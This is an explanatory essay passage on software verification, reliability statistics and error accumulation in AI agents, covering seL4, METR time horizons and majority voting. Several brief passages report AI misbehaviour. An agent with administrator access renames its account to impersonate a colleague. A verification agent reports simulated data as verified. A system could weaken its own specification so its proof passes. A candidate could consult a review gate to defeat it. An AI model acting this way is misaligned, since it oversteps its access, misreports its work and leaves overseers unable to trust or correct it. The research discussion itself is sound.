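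Moser and colleagues exempt gates with a human reviewer from their theorems, because a gate that consults a person is not a program that always finishes. But if a candidate can ask the same reviewer the same question and get the same answer, it can do the opposite of what the answer calls for, as q does in the example. Human review therefore helps mainly because candidates usually cannot consult the reviewer this way, and because people may notice problems that an automatic test does not check for.

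Panigrahy and Sharan do not claim that people reason better than AI systems overall. They distance their result from an argument by the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose, who held that people can see the truth of statements that a formal system cannot prove, and so have insights that no machine can have. A standard objection to that argument is that people cannot be certain their own reasoning is sound. Panigrahy and Sharan also note that their theorem is about the worst case, so a system that fails on G could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. Current AI systems make mistakes, so they aren't accurate in the sense the theorem requires.

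Builders could train a successor, A′, to give the right answer about G. Panigrahy and Sharan reply that there is then another program, built around A′, on which A′ must abstain. They are right, so no system in the series will be complete. But A′ has solved a problem that A could not, its own successor can solve one that A′ could not, and the theorem does not imply that the series must end.

Hall suggests that there may be a threshold of learning ability above which a mind can improve itself without limit, and that the average person may be just below it. The scientific community seems to him to be above it, because it keeps replacing its own concepts and he sees no upper bound on what it can learn. If so, a machine with human-level intelligence could cross the threshold by imitating a community of scientists. This is a conjecture based on an analogy, and the theorems about halting neither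 support nor weaken it.

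## What testing and formal proof can show about a large program

Engineers who check ordinary programs usually run out of time and money long before they reach an undecidable question. Symons and Horner (2019), in *Why there is no general solution to the problem of software verification*, accept that someone could set aside the self-referring programs behind Turing's proof and test the rest. They argue that testing would still fail as a general method, because even a short program can run in too many ways for anyone to test them all.

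### Counting the paths through a program

Each two-way branch doubles the number of paths through a program, so a program of M lines with a branch every N lines has 2^(M/N) paths. Symons and Horner's example, a 1,000-line program with a hundred branches, has about 10^30. Doubling the program's length squares the number of paths, and loops add more. A 1,000-line program is small. Symons and Horner cite about 100,000 lines for a large scientific simulator, at least a million for the Linux operating system and a reported 61 million for Facebook's software.

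Even testing every path through a program wouldn't find every error. For example, an instruction that divides one number by another may fail only when the second number is zero. A test with any other second number can follow the same path without triggering the failure.

But testers can find most faults without trying every path, because few faults depend on all hundred branches. Suppose each fault appears whenever two particular branches go in two particular directions. A hundred branches form 4,950 pairs with four combinations each, which makes 19,800 combinations, and a single run covers 4,950 of them. If each branch is equally likely to go either way, independently of the others, sixty random runs will almost certainly cover all 19,800. For faults that depend on three branches, about 150 runs are enough. In real programs, however, some conditions hardly ever occur with random inputs,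 so random testing can easily miss the faults behind them.

Programmers also divide programs into parts to check separately. A contract for a part states what it requires of its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs. A type, such as "whole number" or "date", is a simple contract that software can often check automatically. If the program with a hundred branches consists of ten parts with ten branches each, every part has 1,024 paths, for a total of 10,240. A computer can often run that many tests in seconds. Symons and Horner say that testing can hardly begin to cover the paths of a program with more than about ten branches, which sets the threshold much too low. Checking parts separately works only if the contracts include everything that one part needs from another, and joining the parts can produce errors that none of them had alone.

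### How much a run without failures shows

Testers can also estimate a program's failure rate without knowing anything about its paths. Suppose they draw independent tests from the situations in which people will use the program, and it fails each test with probability p. The probability that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. This falls below 0.05 when p is more than about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n tests without a failure, testers can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

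The rule applies to any event that has not happened yet. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons. For example, after 300 operations without a certain complication, its risk could still be as high as 1 per cent.

Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calculates how much testing is needed for safety systems that act only on demand, such as those that shut down a nuclear reactor. To show with 99 per cent confidence that such a system fails on no more than one demand in 1,000, testers must run about 4,600 demands without a failure. For one in 10,000, they must run about 46,000. Engineers ran a test on this scale for the protection software at Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England.

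Some systems have much stricter requirements, such as the often-quoted one for civil aircraft of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting this requirement would have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years, and an aircraft may have many critical systems. By the 3/n rule, showing that a system meets the requirement takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of testing on one machine.

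Running many copies at once shortens the wait, but often not by enough. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a stricter target of a one in a billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this target would run for an average of about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies, testers would still wait an average of 114 years to see one.

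Butler and Finelli's calculation depends on the number of inputs as well as the number of hours. A flight-control computer may receive ten inputs per second, which gives it 360,000 chances to fail in ten hours of flying. If a system received one input per day and each test took a tenth of a second, testing to the same target would take an expected 1.3 years. Butler and Finelli warn that slower systems usually need more time for each input, and that someone also has to check whether each answer was correct.

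Littlewood and Strigini reach similar conclusions by asking what an observer should believe about a program's future. If the observer starts with no information and the program then runs for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

The observer should therefore give even odds that the program will run without failure for as long again. To give even odds on a billion hours, the observer would need to have seen a billion hours without failure. The observer could be more confident only with very strong reasons to trust the program before testing began. A development method's past success is weak evidence, because few projects have measured how reliable their programs turned out to be.

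These calculations concern what engineers can show in advance, and a program may turn out to be much more reliable than they can show. Littlewood notes that some systems have proved extremely reliable in service. According to Littlewood and Strigini, Bell's telephone switches in the United States were reportedly down for no more than three minutes a year until a large outage in January 1990. Widely used software also accumulates operating hours quickly. A program running on a million machines reaches three billion hours in about four months, but its users suffer any failures that occur during that time.

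Failure-free hours of testing are evidence only about the version tested. Littlewood explains that a repair may introduce a fault worse than the one it fixes, so a cautious engineer treats the repaired program as new and restarts the count. A self-improving system that replaced its program every week would have to restart the count every week. Even on a million machines, a week without failures could show only that the failure rate was below about one in 56 million hours. That would be more than enough for a program that drafts letters, but it would not show that the program met the aircraft requirement. The statistical limit therefore matters most for rare and catastrophic failures. By contrast, about 3,000 representative tasks without a failure are enough to show that an assistant fails on fewer than one task in a thousand.

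Faster computers have moved the limit since 1993. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini revisited their earlier paper and observed that engineers could now simulate very long tests. Other doubts then become more important. The software that runs the tests may be faulty, and so may the test oracle, which decides whether an output is correct. If an oracle wrongly passes one bad answer in a million, a longer test won't remove that doubt. They also objected to readers taking fixed numerical limits from the earlier paper, because the limits depend on the system and the available evidence, and move as technology changes.

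### Faults that hardly anyone meets

Large programs contain many faults even after testing. *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (Yampolskiy, 2016) cites estimates ranging from 2.3 to 50 faults per thousand lines, which would mean 2,300 to 50,000 in a million-line program. People rely on programs of that size every day, largely because most of the faults almost never cause a failure.

The best-known evidence is the data E. N. Adams published in 1984 on nine IBM software products. Littlewood reprints Adams's estimates of how often different kinds of faults cause failures. The first two columns below give the estimates for one product, with the times converted from months. The third is calculated from them by multiplying the share of faults in each group by how often a fault in that group causes a failure.

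| Average time before a fault shows itself | Share of faults | Share of failures |
|---|---:|---:|
| 5,000 years | 34.2% | 0.7% |
| 1,600 years | 28.8% | 1.7% |
| 500 years | 17.8% | 3.4% |
| 160 years | 10.3% | 6.3% |
| 50 years | 5.0% | 9.6% |
| 16 years | 2.1% | 12.7% |
| 5 years | 1.2% | 23.1% |
| 19 months | 0.7% | 42.5% |

About a third of the faults cause less than 1 per cent of the failures, while the worst 2 per cent cause about two-thirds. The other eight products have a similar distribution. A programmer who removed only that 2 per cent would leave nearly all the faults in place and still make the program about three times as reliable.

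The figures show how often failures occur, but not how serious they are, and one of the rare faults may be the one that causes an accident. A fault that appears once in 5,000 years on a single installation will also appear about twice a year if 10,000 customers run the program. An attacker who knows about a fault can trigger it at will.

Debugging has diminishing returns because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command-and-control system whose programmers repaired faults as they found them. After 6,380 seconds of running time and 40 failures, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 seconds. After 74,364 seconds and 130 failures, the running time had grown nearly twelvefold, but the estimate had grown less than fourfold, to 1,054 seconds.

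The returns diminish, but a simple calculation shows that they needn't stop. Suppose that programmers repair each fault perfectly the first time it causes a failure. A fault that shows itself at a rate of λ per hour is still present after T hours with probability e^(−λT), so its average contribution to the failure rate is

λ · e^(−λT).

After T hours of use, frequent faults add little to the program's expected failure rate because someone has probably repaired them, and rare faults add little because they seldom cause a failure. A fault adds the most, 1/(eT), when its own failure rate λ equals 1/T, with e about 2.718. A program that started with N faults therefore has an expected failure rate of at most N/(eT), whatever the mixture of frequent and rare ones. For a program that started with 2,300 faults, this bound is one failure in about 1,200 hours after a million hours of use, and one in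 about 120,000 hours after a hundred million.

This partly answers Yampolskiy's worry about harmless-looking errors that survive from one generation to the next. Such errors are hard to remove, but they survive because they rarely cause failures. The bound fails if repairs introduce new faults or if people start using the program differently, since a fault that caused a failure once in 5,000 years under the old use can cause one every day under the new use.

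Faults are also unevenly spread across a program, which helps testers find them. *A replicated quantitative analysis of fault distributions in complex software systems* examined three successive telecommunications projects and confirmed that a small number of modules contained a majority of the faults. *One code path dominates method execution* (2025), a post on the software-research blog Shape of Code, offers one possible explanation, which is that users run only a small part of a program and report the faults they meet there, though it notes that very little data supports this. If the explanation is right, modules with few reported faults may contain many that nobody has yet encountered.

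### The proof of an operating-system kernel

A formal proof can cover every input, including those no user has tried. The best-known proof about a substantial program is for seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel is the small central part of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps other programs from interfering with one another.

According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group that developed it, the kernel has 8,700 lines in the programming language C and 600 lines of assembly code, which is close to raw machine instructions. The proof covers 7,500 of the lines in C. People wrote the proof's 200,000 lines by hand, and the proof assistant Isabelle checked them. Design, documentation, programming and proof took about 25 person-years, including much new research and work on new tools. The proof has about 27 lines for each verified line of code, and the project took about one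 person-year for every 300 verified lines.

With a branch every ten lines, 7,500 lines of code would have about 10^226 paths. A proof can deal with so many because it can cover them together. Suppose that a piece of code sets y to x if x is zero or more, and to −x otherwise. Either way, y ends up zero or more. Once the proof has established this for both sides of the branch, the rest of it can use that fact regardless of which side the program took. Each branch therefore only adds to the work of the proof, even though it multiplies the number of paths.

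Attempting this small proof would also reveal a fault. Computers commonly store whole numbers in 32 bits, which can hold values from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. When x is the lowest of these, −x is too large to store, and the proof cannot succeed until the programmer handles that case. A thousand tests with random values of x would almost certainly miss it.

Proof therefore takes a lot of work, but unlike testing every path, it is not hopeless. At seL4's rate, verifying a million lines would take over 3,000 person-years, and Facebook's 61 million lines would take about 200,000. These estimates are rough. Later projects can reuse tools that the seL4 group had to invent, but large programs may be harder to verify per line, and the group designed its kernel with verification in mind. Most companies would not fund that much work for a program whose failures are merely annoying.

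Proof also works in practice. In a study cited by the seL4 project, researchers used Csmith, a tool for finding compiler errors, to look for cases where compilers produced wrong code. They spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert, a compiler with a proof of correctness. As of early 2011, its development version was the only compiler they had tested in which Csmith could not find such errors. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that no such problems yet existed. CompCert and seL4 suggest that some such problems now exist.

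### What a proof leaves open

The first seL4 proof showed that the kernel's C code matches an abstract description of what the kernel should do. In *seL4*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues say they assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and the code that starts the machine were correct. A fault in any of these could make the kernel fail despite the proof.

Later work removed some of the assumptions. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe a proof that the kernel's machine instructions correctly carry out the C code, so users no longer have to trust the compiler. They also proved that the kernel enforces its rules about which programs may access what. But a proof about software cannot guarantee that a memory chip will work, and Trustworthy Systems acknowledges that users may expect things of the kernel that the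 proofs don't cover.

A wrong specification is harder to guard against. Trustworthy Systems compares a specification to a contract, which may include something its writers didn't intend or leave out something they did. For example, a specification for bank transfers might require that the sender's balance fall by the stated amount and the recipient's rise by the same amount. A program that accepts a transfer of minus £100 would meet this specification while letting the sender take £100 from the recipient. Someone who understands what banks are for has to notice that a rule against negative amounts is missing.

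Yampolskiy makes the more general objection that a proof is only as trustworthy as its checker, which needs a checker of its own, and so on without end. He concludes that people can approach certainty about a program but never reach it. This is correct, but it doesn't make the uncertainty grow with the size of the program. The same proof checker can verify thousands of programs, so its users have many chances to discover its faults, and its makers can keep the trusted part small. The regress also gives no reason to expect programs to stop improving.

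Engineers can also combine proof with testing, using each where it is practical. Littlewood considers a safety system with a complex main part and a much simpler backup. Suppose tests show that the main part fails on no more than one demand in 10,000, and a proof leaves only a one in 100 chance that the backup contains any fault. If the two are independent, multiplying these figures gives a failure rate of at most one in a million demands. Showing this by testing the whole system would take about three million demands without a failure. The method works only if the backup is simple enough for a proof to make faults that unlikely.

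At Sizewell B, experts had evidence from how the software was written, from automatic analysis of its code and from intensive testing, but the tests they considered did not represent the demands of actual operation. They agreed that the evidence was too weak to support the original requirement of no more than one failure in 10,000 demands, but did support one in 1,000. A review of the whole plant then found that one in 1,000 was sufficient.

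Anyone checking an AI system can apply these methods to the hand-written code around the learned weights. A proof could show, for example, that a program which grants permissions never lets the system open certain files. It could not show that the system gives good advice, because nobody has formally specified what good advice is.

### Where AI can lower the cost

Much of the work in producing a verified program is writing its proof, and AI reduces that work to the extent that it can write the proof instead. An AI system can be useful here even if it is unreliable, because a proof checker applies the same rules to every step, whoever wrote it. If a system produces ninety-nine wrong proofs and one right one, the checker rejects the wrong ones, and only computing time is wasted. If AI reduced the labour per line to a hundredth of what seL4 needed, a million lines would take about 33 person-years,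 which an ordinary company could manage.

A proof checker doesn't check whether the specification describes what people want. A system that writes both the specification and the proof can make its task easier by requiring less of the program, and the checker will still accept the proof. Someone therefore has to read the specification and judge it. That is usually less work than writing the proof, but it requires knowing what the program is for, and it gets harder the more the program is supposed to do.

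AI could also change how people find faults. Ordinary use reveals a fault only when the right circumstances occur, which takes thousands of years for a third of the faults in Adams's data. A reader who understands the code can find a fault without waiting for those circumstances, for example by checking what happens when a program divides by a number that could be zero. AI systems that read code this way could remove faults that use alone would hardly ever expose, including harmless-looking errors that might otherwise pass from one generation of software to the next. An attacker with the same system could find them too, so the benefit depends on who finds a fault first and how quickly its repair reaches users.

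A search of this kind gives little information about how many faults remain. The 3/n rule applies to tests drawn from ordinary use, whereas a good searcher concentrates on places where faults seem likely. If it finds fifty faults and programmers repair them all, five or five thousand could remain.

Testers can estimate how many faults remain in a program by comparing two searches, a method biologists use to count animals. Suppose one search finds 50 faults, another finds 40, and 20 appear in both. The second search found 20 of the first one's 50, or 40 per cent. If the searches are independent and all faults are equally easy to find, the second probably found about 40 per cent of all the faults, so there were about 100 in total. Together the searches found 70, which leaves about 30 still to be found.

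Two AI systems with similar training are unlikely to be independent. They would tend to find and miss the same faults, and the large overlap would make the estimate too low. In the extreme case, both report the same 50 faults and the estimated number remaining is zero, however many both have missed.

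## How errors combine when unreliable parts are joined

According to the argument's fifth premise, errors accumulate partly because large systems consist of many joined parts. The simplest mathematical version concerns a task of n steps, each of which succeeds with probability p. If the steps succeed or fail independently and nobody repairs a mistake, the whole task succeeds with probability

p^n.

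With p = 0.99, a ten-step task succeeds 90 per cent of the time, a hundred-step task 37 per cent of the time, and a thousand-step task about once in 23,000 attempts. In a 2023 debate, the computer scientist Yann LeCun used this kind of reasoning against language models, AI systems that produce text one fragment at a time, and described them on a slide as "doomed".

The formula can also be turned round to give the longest task that succeeds with a chosen probability s. Setting p^n equal to s and taking logarithms gives

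n = ln(s) / ln(p).

For s = 0.5, the task can have about 69 steps at p = 0.99 and about 693 at p = 0.999, so cutting the error rate to a tenth allows a task about ten times as long. Requiring the task to succeed 99 per cent of the time, rather than half the time, reduces the length at p = 0.999 from about 693 steps to only ten.

Correcting errors has the same effect as making fewer of them. If a system makes an error on one step in a hundred but promptly corrects nine out of ten, a lasting error enters on one step in a thousand. The number of steps it can complete with a 50% chance of no lasting error then rises from 69 to 693. The pessimistic result therefore depends at least as much on the assumption that nobody repairs mistakes as on the number of parts.

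### Long chains of easy steps

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) draws an optimistic conclusion from the same formula. The length of the tasks that a model can complete can keep doubling while its scores on short tasks level off. For example, a model that improves from 99 to 99.9 per cent on a test of single steps gains less than one percentage point, but it can complete tasks ten times as long.

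They also tested whether real models make mistakes at a constant rate. They gave each model a dictionary of common five-letter words, each assigned a whole number from −99 to 99. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total, so it needed no outside knowledge and didn't have to plan. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 per cent chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. If its accuracy had stayed at 99 per cent per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50 per cent until about turn 69.

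To find out why the models' accuracy fell as the task went on, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the model's previous answers was wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Even with no errors in the record, accuracy was somewhat lower than at the start, though this drop almost vanished in models with more than 200 billion weights. Errors in the record lowered accuracy further, and here the largest models did no better. This may be because language models are trained to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is most likely to continue with more mistakes.

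p^n overestimated these models' reliability because one error made the next more likely. But versions of Qwen3 trained to write out their reasoning before answering did not show this effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. In models without this training, deleting the earlier turns from the input reduced the effect. So this kind of error accumulation was specific to a particular design and could be remedied.

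In another test, the models had to add up many numbers in a single turn. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps with at least 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the length formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to roughly one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps, and Claude 4 Sonnet's to one in 1,900. These rates come from 2025 models doing addition and may not apply to real projects, where steps vary widely in difficulty.

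### Whether agents fail at a constant rate

Software tasks provide a more realistic test. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives such tasks to AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to work through many steps. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rates each task by how long a human expert needs to complete it. For each agent, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from this time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it is 80%.

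Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of human working time. An agent would then have a half-life, like a radioactive atom. Doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success, so an agent with an even chance of finishing Monday's work would have one chance in four of finishing Monday's and Tuesday's. The ratio of the two horizons would be the same for every agent:

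80% horizon / 50% horizon = ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) ≈ 0.32.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had horizons of 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough, given the noise in the data. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

The assumption of a constant failure rate fit later results less well. In December 2025, METR reported a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon was therefore 0.09. A constant failure rate predicts a ratio of 0.32, which would have put the 80% horizon at about 93 minutes. Ratios for other agents had also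 fallen below 0.32. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average slope for the fitted curves at which the odds of failure rise 1.8-fold each time the task length doubles, which implies a ratio of about 0.20.

Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data with a formula that allows the failure rate to change during a task. In this formula, the Weibull distribution, the chance of getting through a task of length t is

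exp(−(t/c)^k),

where c sets the time scale and k the shape. At k = 1 the failure rate is constant. Below 1 it falls as the task goes on, so that an agent that has survived the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. The ratio of the two horizons becomes 0.32^(1/k), or about 0.15 at k = 0.6.

Every model in the data had a k below 1. The leading models had values between 0.6 and 0.9, compared with about 0.37 for people. More capable models had a lower failure rate throughout, but their k was no closer to the human value. These results convinced Ord, who gave up the constant hazard rate in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. But they don't explain Claude Opus 4.5's ratio of 0.09, which would require a k of about 0.48. Hamilton's estimate of k for that model was similar to those for other AI agents. Ord said he was puzzled and suspected noise.

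Noise could account for much of it. Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon had a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and only 14 of METR's tasks took people between one and four hours, according to *How to game the METR plot*. At the lower end of that interval, a constant rate would predict an 80% horizon of 35 minutes, not far from the 27 that METR reported. METR has since enlarged its set of tasks, but it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest and estimated the rest, according to its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). METR also corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated the 50% horizons of recent models by up to about a fifth, as its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes.

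A falling failure rate may mean that agents recover from their mistakes, as Hamilton leans towards thinking, or that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, as Ord's first paper suggests. For example, an agent might have a half-life of ten minutes on half of its tasks and ten hours on the other half. Its failure rate is constant within every task, but it fails most of the hard tasks early. The tasks still running are then mostly easy ones, so the overall rate appears to fall. This agent has an 80% horizon of about 7 minutes and a 50% horizon of about 44 minutes, a ratio of about one sixth.

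METR's results for GPT-5 at least partly support this explanation. METR runs each task six times. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt were an independent toss of a fair coin, only 3 per cent of tasks would have six identical results. The agent's success evidently depended much more on the task than on luck during the attempt.

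Multiplying average success rates can therefore give the wrong estimate of how reliable such agents will be when joined together. A long chain of tasks can be reliable if the agent nearly always completes each one. But a single task that the agent always fails will break the chain, however many times it retries.

The data are weakest at the high success rates that large systems require of their parts. For a chain of a hundred parts to work half the time, each part has to succeed 99.3% of the time. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, and very short ones. For an agent with a 50% horizon of five hours, a constant failure rate implies a 99% horizon of about four minutes, while a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 implies about 16 seconds. Ord notes that the Weibull estimate is a twentieth of the one from METR's own type of curve, although both curves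 fit the data about equally well. Any estimate of a hundred-part system's reliability based on published horizons therefore depends mostly on the choice of curve.

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

A machine can be more reliable than its parts. In 1956, the mathematician John von Neumann proved that a computer built from components that sometimes fail at random can still carry out long calculations correctly, provided that the components fail independently and not too often. His design carries each signal on several lines at once and repeatedly takes a majority vote among them.

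A small calculation shows why this works. If a signal passes along a single line through a hundred components, each of which flips it 1 per cent of the time, it comes out wrong 43 per cent of the time. Now replace each component with a voter that receives three independent copies of the signal and outputs the majority. Let x be the chance that any one copy is wrong. At least two of the three are wrong with probability 3x² − 2x³. If the voter itself flips its output with probability e, the new chance of error is

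e + (1 − 2e)(3x² − 2x³).

If e is 1 per cent and each copy is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the voter's output is wrong 3.7 per cent of the time. Feeding three such outputs into another voter reduces the error rate to 1.4 per cent. After a few more stages it settles at 1.03 per cent and stays there, however many stages the machine has. A bundle of many lines still carries a clear message when about 1 per cent of them are wrong at any moment.

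In this formula, the method works as long as the voters fail less than one time in six. Errors still occur at every stage, but they no longer accumulate from one stage to the next. The method requires extra hardware, and computer memory, communication networks and experimental quantum computers all depend on forms of the same idea that require less of it.

### A million steps without a mistake

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) applied redundancy to language models in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their system, MAKER, divides a task into the smallest possible steps and asks a model for each step several times. It accepts the first answer to lead every other by k votes.

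In the worst case, all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer. Consider any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k votes ahead. Exchanging the right and wrong votes turns it into a sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The first sequence contains k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the second. The same holds for every such pair, and the chance that the vote ends with the wrong answer is therefore

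1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))^k).

With p = 0.99, the vote is wrong about once in 9,800 steps at k = 2, once in 970,000 at k = 3 and once in 96 million at k = 4. The table gives the resulting chance of completing 2^20 − 1 (1,048,575) steps without a mistake. At k = 1 the first answer wins, so there is no real vote.

| Lead required (k) | Model wrong once in 100 answers | Model wrong once in 1,000 answers |
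|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 2 | practically 0 | 35% |
| 3 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 99% | over 99.99% |

Raising k from 3 to 4 requires about one more answer per step and turns probable failure into near-certain success. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so longer tasks need little extra. At p = 0.99, a billion-step task would succeed 90 per cent of the time with k = 5 and 99.9 per cent with k = 6.

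The votes have to come often. If each agent did a thousand steps before the vote, only about one answer in 23,000 would be entirely correct at p = 0.99, and the system would spend nearly all its effort on unusable answers. This may partly explain why Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting only marginally lengthened the tasks their models completed in one turn, since those models carried out many steps before giving each answer put to the vote.

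The test task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Twenty disks require 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading language models working alone failed almost completely beyond five or six disks, which require at most 63 moves. Meyerson and colleagues used gpt-4.1-mini, a small, cheap model that made an error on roughly one step in a thousand. With k set to 3, the system completed the 20-disk puzzle without a mistake.

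It needed at least three answers per step, or more than three million in all. Meyerson and colleagues chose the model by estimating each candidate's total cost from its price and error rate. They calculated that their choice saved thousands of dollars compared with the other proprietary models. An expensive reasoning model would have cost more even if it never made a mistake, because it would still have had to answer once per step. For this kind of work, making a mediocre component reliable through repeated checks was cheaper than using a better component.

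The puzzle suited the method unusually well. Every prompt contained the strategy, which determines each move from the previous one and the current position. The position also contains everything an agent needs to know about the past. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only the execution of a plan, not the insight needed to make one. A programmer could solve the same puzzle with a few lines of ordinary code.

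In most projects, finding the steps is a large part of the work. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, collected more than 3,100 runs by agents based on GPT-5 variants and Claude models, using web, operating-system, database and robotics tasks that they lengthened in stages. As the tasks grew, failures of planning and memory became dominant. Voting on each small step doesn't help if the plan that defines the steps is wrong. Meyerson and colleagues have also tried voting on the plan, but only in preliminary experiments on multiplication, where the system had to break a calculation into smaller ones without learning anything new about the world. It solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95 per cent of those with six-digit numbers. It is still unknown whether most important problems can be divided this way.

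### When the voters make the same mistake

The voting formula also requires the right answer to be more popular than any wrong one at every step. If most voters give the same wrong answer at an average of one step in a million, a task of 2^20 − 1 steps (about a million) has a 35 per cent chance of containing no such step. The whole task therefore cannot succeed more than about 35 per cent of the time, whatever the value of k.

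Extra votes make an error more likely on a step where the model gives one wrong answer more often than the right one. If the model gives the right answer 40 per cent of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise, a single vote is wrong 60 per cent of the time. Requiring an answer to lead by four votes raises the error rate to 84 per cent, and requiring a lead of ten raises it to 98 per cent.

The length formula then applies again, with the rate of shared errors in place of the rate of all errors. At one shared error per million steps, a task can have about 693,000 steps and still succeed half the time. Without voting, the limit was 69 steps, so voting has raised it about ten-thousandfold. Builders can raise it further only by reducing the shared errors.

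These errors are hard to find in advance. Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues had gpt-4.1-mini answer 10,000 random steps twice, and it got no step wrong both times. By the 3/n rule, this shows only that fewer than about three steps in 10,000 have this problem, so the whole puzzle could still contain some 300. The full run did contain shared errors. If errors had been independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on one or two steps at most, but the number was much higher when the system accepted very long answers and repaired badly formatted ones.

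Meyerson and colleagues reduced errors by discarding suspicious answers. Roughly 10 per cent of answers longer than about 700 tokens (fragments of text) were wrong, because the model's reasoning had become muddled and repetitive. Their system, MAKER, discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, then prompted the model again.

One step still needed 18 votes before the right answer won. In the published examples of its wrong answers, the model read the list of disks on one peg from the wrong end, treated disk 14 as the top disk when the top disk was actually disk 2, and moved disk 13 onto that peg. Two of these answers proposed the same illegal move but recorded the resulting position differently, so they counted as different candidates and split the votes for that move. A short program that enforces the rules of the puzzle would have rejected the move because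 disk 13 can't go on disk 2. Meyerson and colleagues deliberately gave the models no such tools, but the case shows how a different kind of check can remove an error that many similar voters share.

Using different programmers doesn't guarantee different mistakes either. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programs written independently to the same specification and ran each on a million test cases. Individually the programs were very reliable, but several failed on the same case far more often than if their failures had been independent.

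People who write programs separately can still find the same cases difficult. Suppose 1 per cent of inputs are tricky, each program has a 10 per cent chance of failing on any tricky input, and all programs handle the rest correctly. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000. Two given programs fail together on one input in 10,000, compared with one in a million if their failures were independent. A majority vote among three such programs is wrong on 0.028 per cent of inputs, an error rate about 3.6 times lower than a single program's. With independent failures, it would be more than 300 times lower.

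This supports the objection in the 2017 blog post that a group of AIs checking one another would have the same faults. Copies of one model are an extreme case because their weights are identical. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the question between votes or using different models for different roles, and either should help to some extent. How much depends on how many errors are still shared, which builders have to measure for each system. Multiplying the separate models' error rates can't replace that measurement, because it assumes the errors are independent.

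### Contrary evidence that agents leave unused

Besides using redundancy, a system can catch an error by noticing that something in the results contradicts it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run from a simulated software company in which an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent, logged in as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and then waited for a reply for the remaining 81 turns. It had seen information that showed what was wrong but never stopped to check.

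To find out how common this is, they examined 95 failed runs from two public collections, mostly attempts by teams of agents to answer research questions. The original error occurred at a median of 18 per cent of the way through the run. In 68 runs (72 per cent), the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only 7. In 41, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. In one case, an agent responsible for verification noted that the distances for some gyms were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified.

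An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response in any run completely removed the error. The agents typically made a new plan that changed the next action but kept the mistaken belief behind the old plan. Going back to a saved state from just before the fault would have been enough to fix the error in 35 runs. In 56 runs, the agents would have repeated the fault after going back, because it lay in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop.

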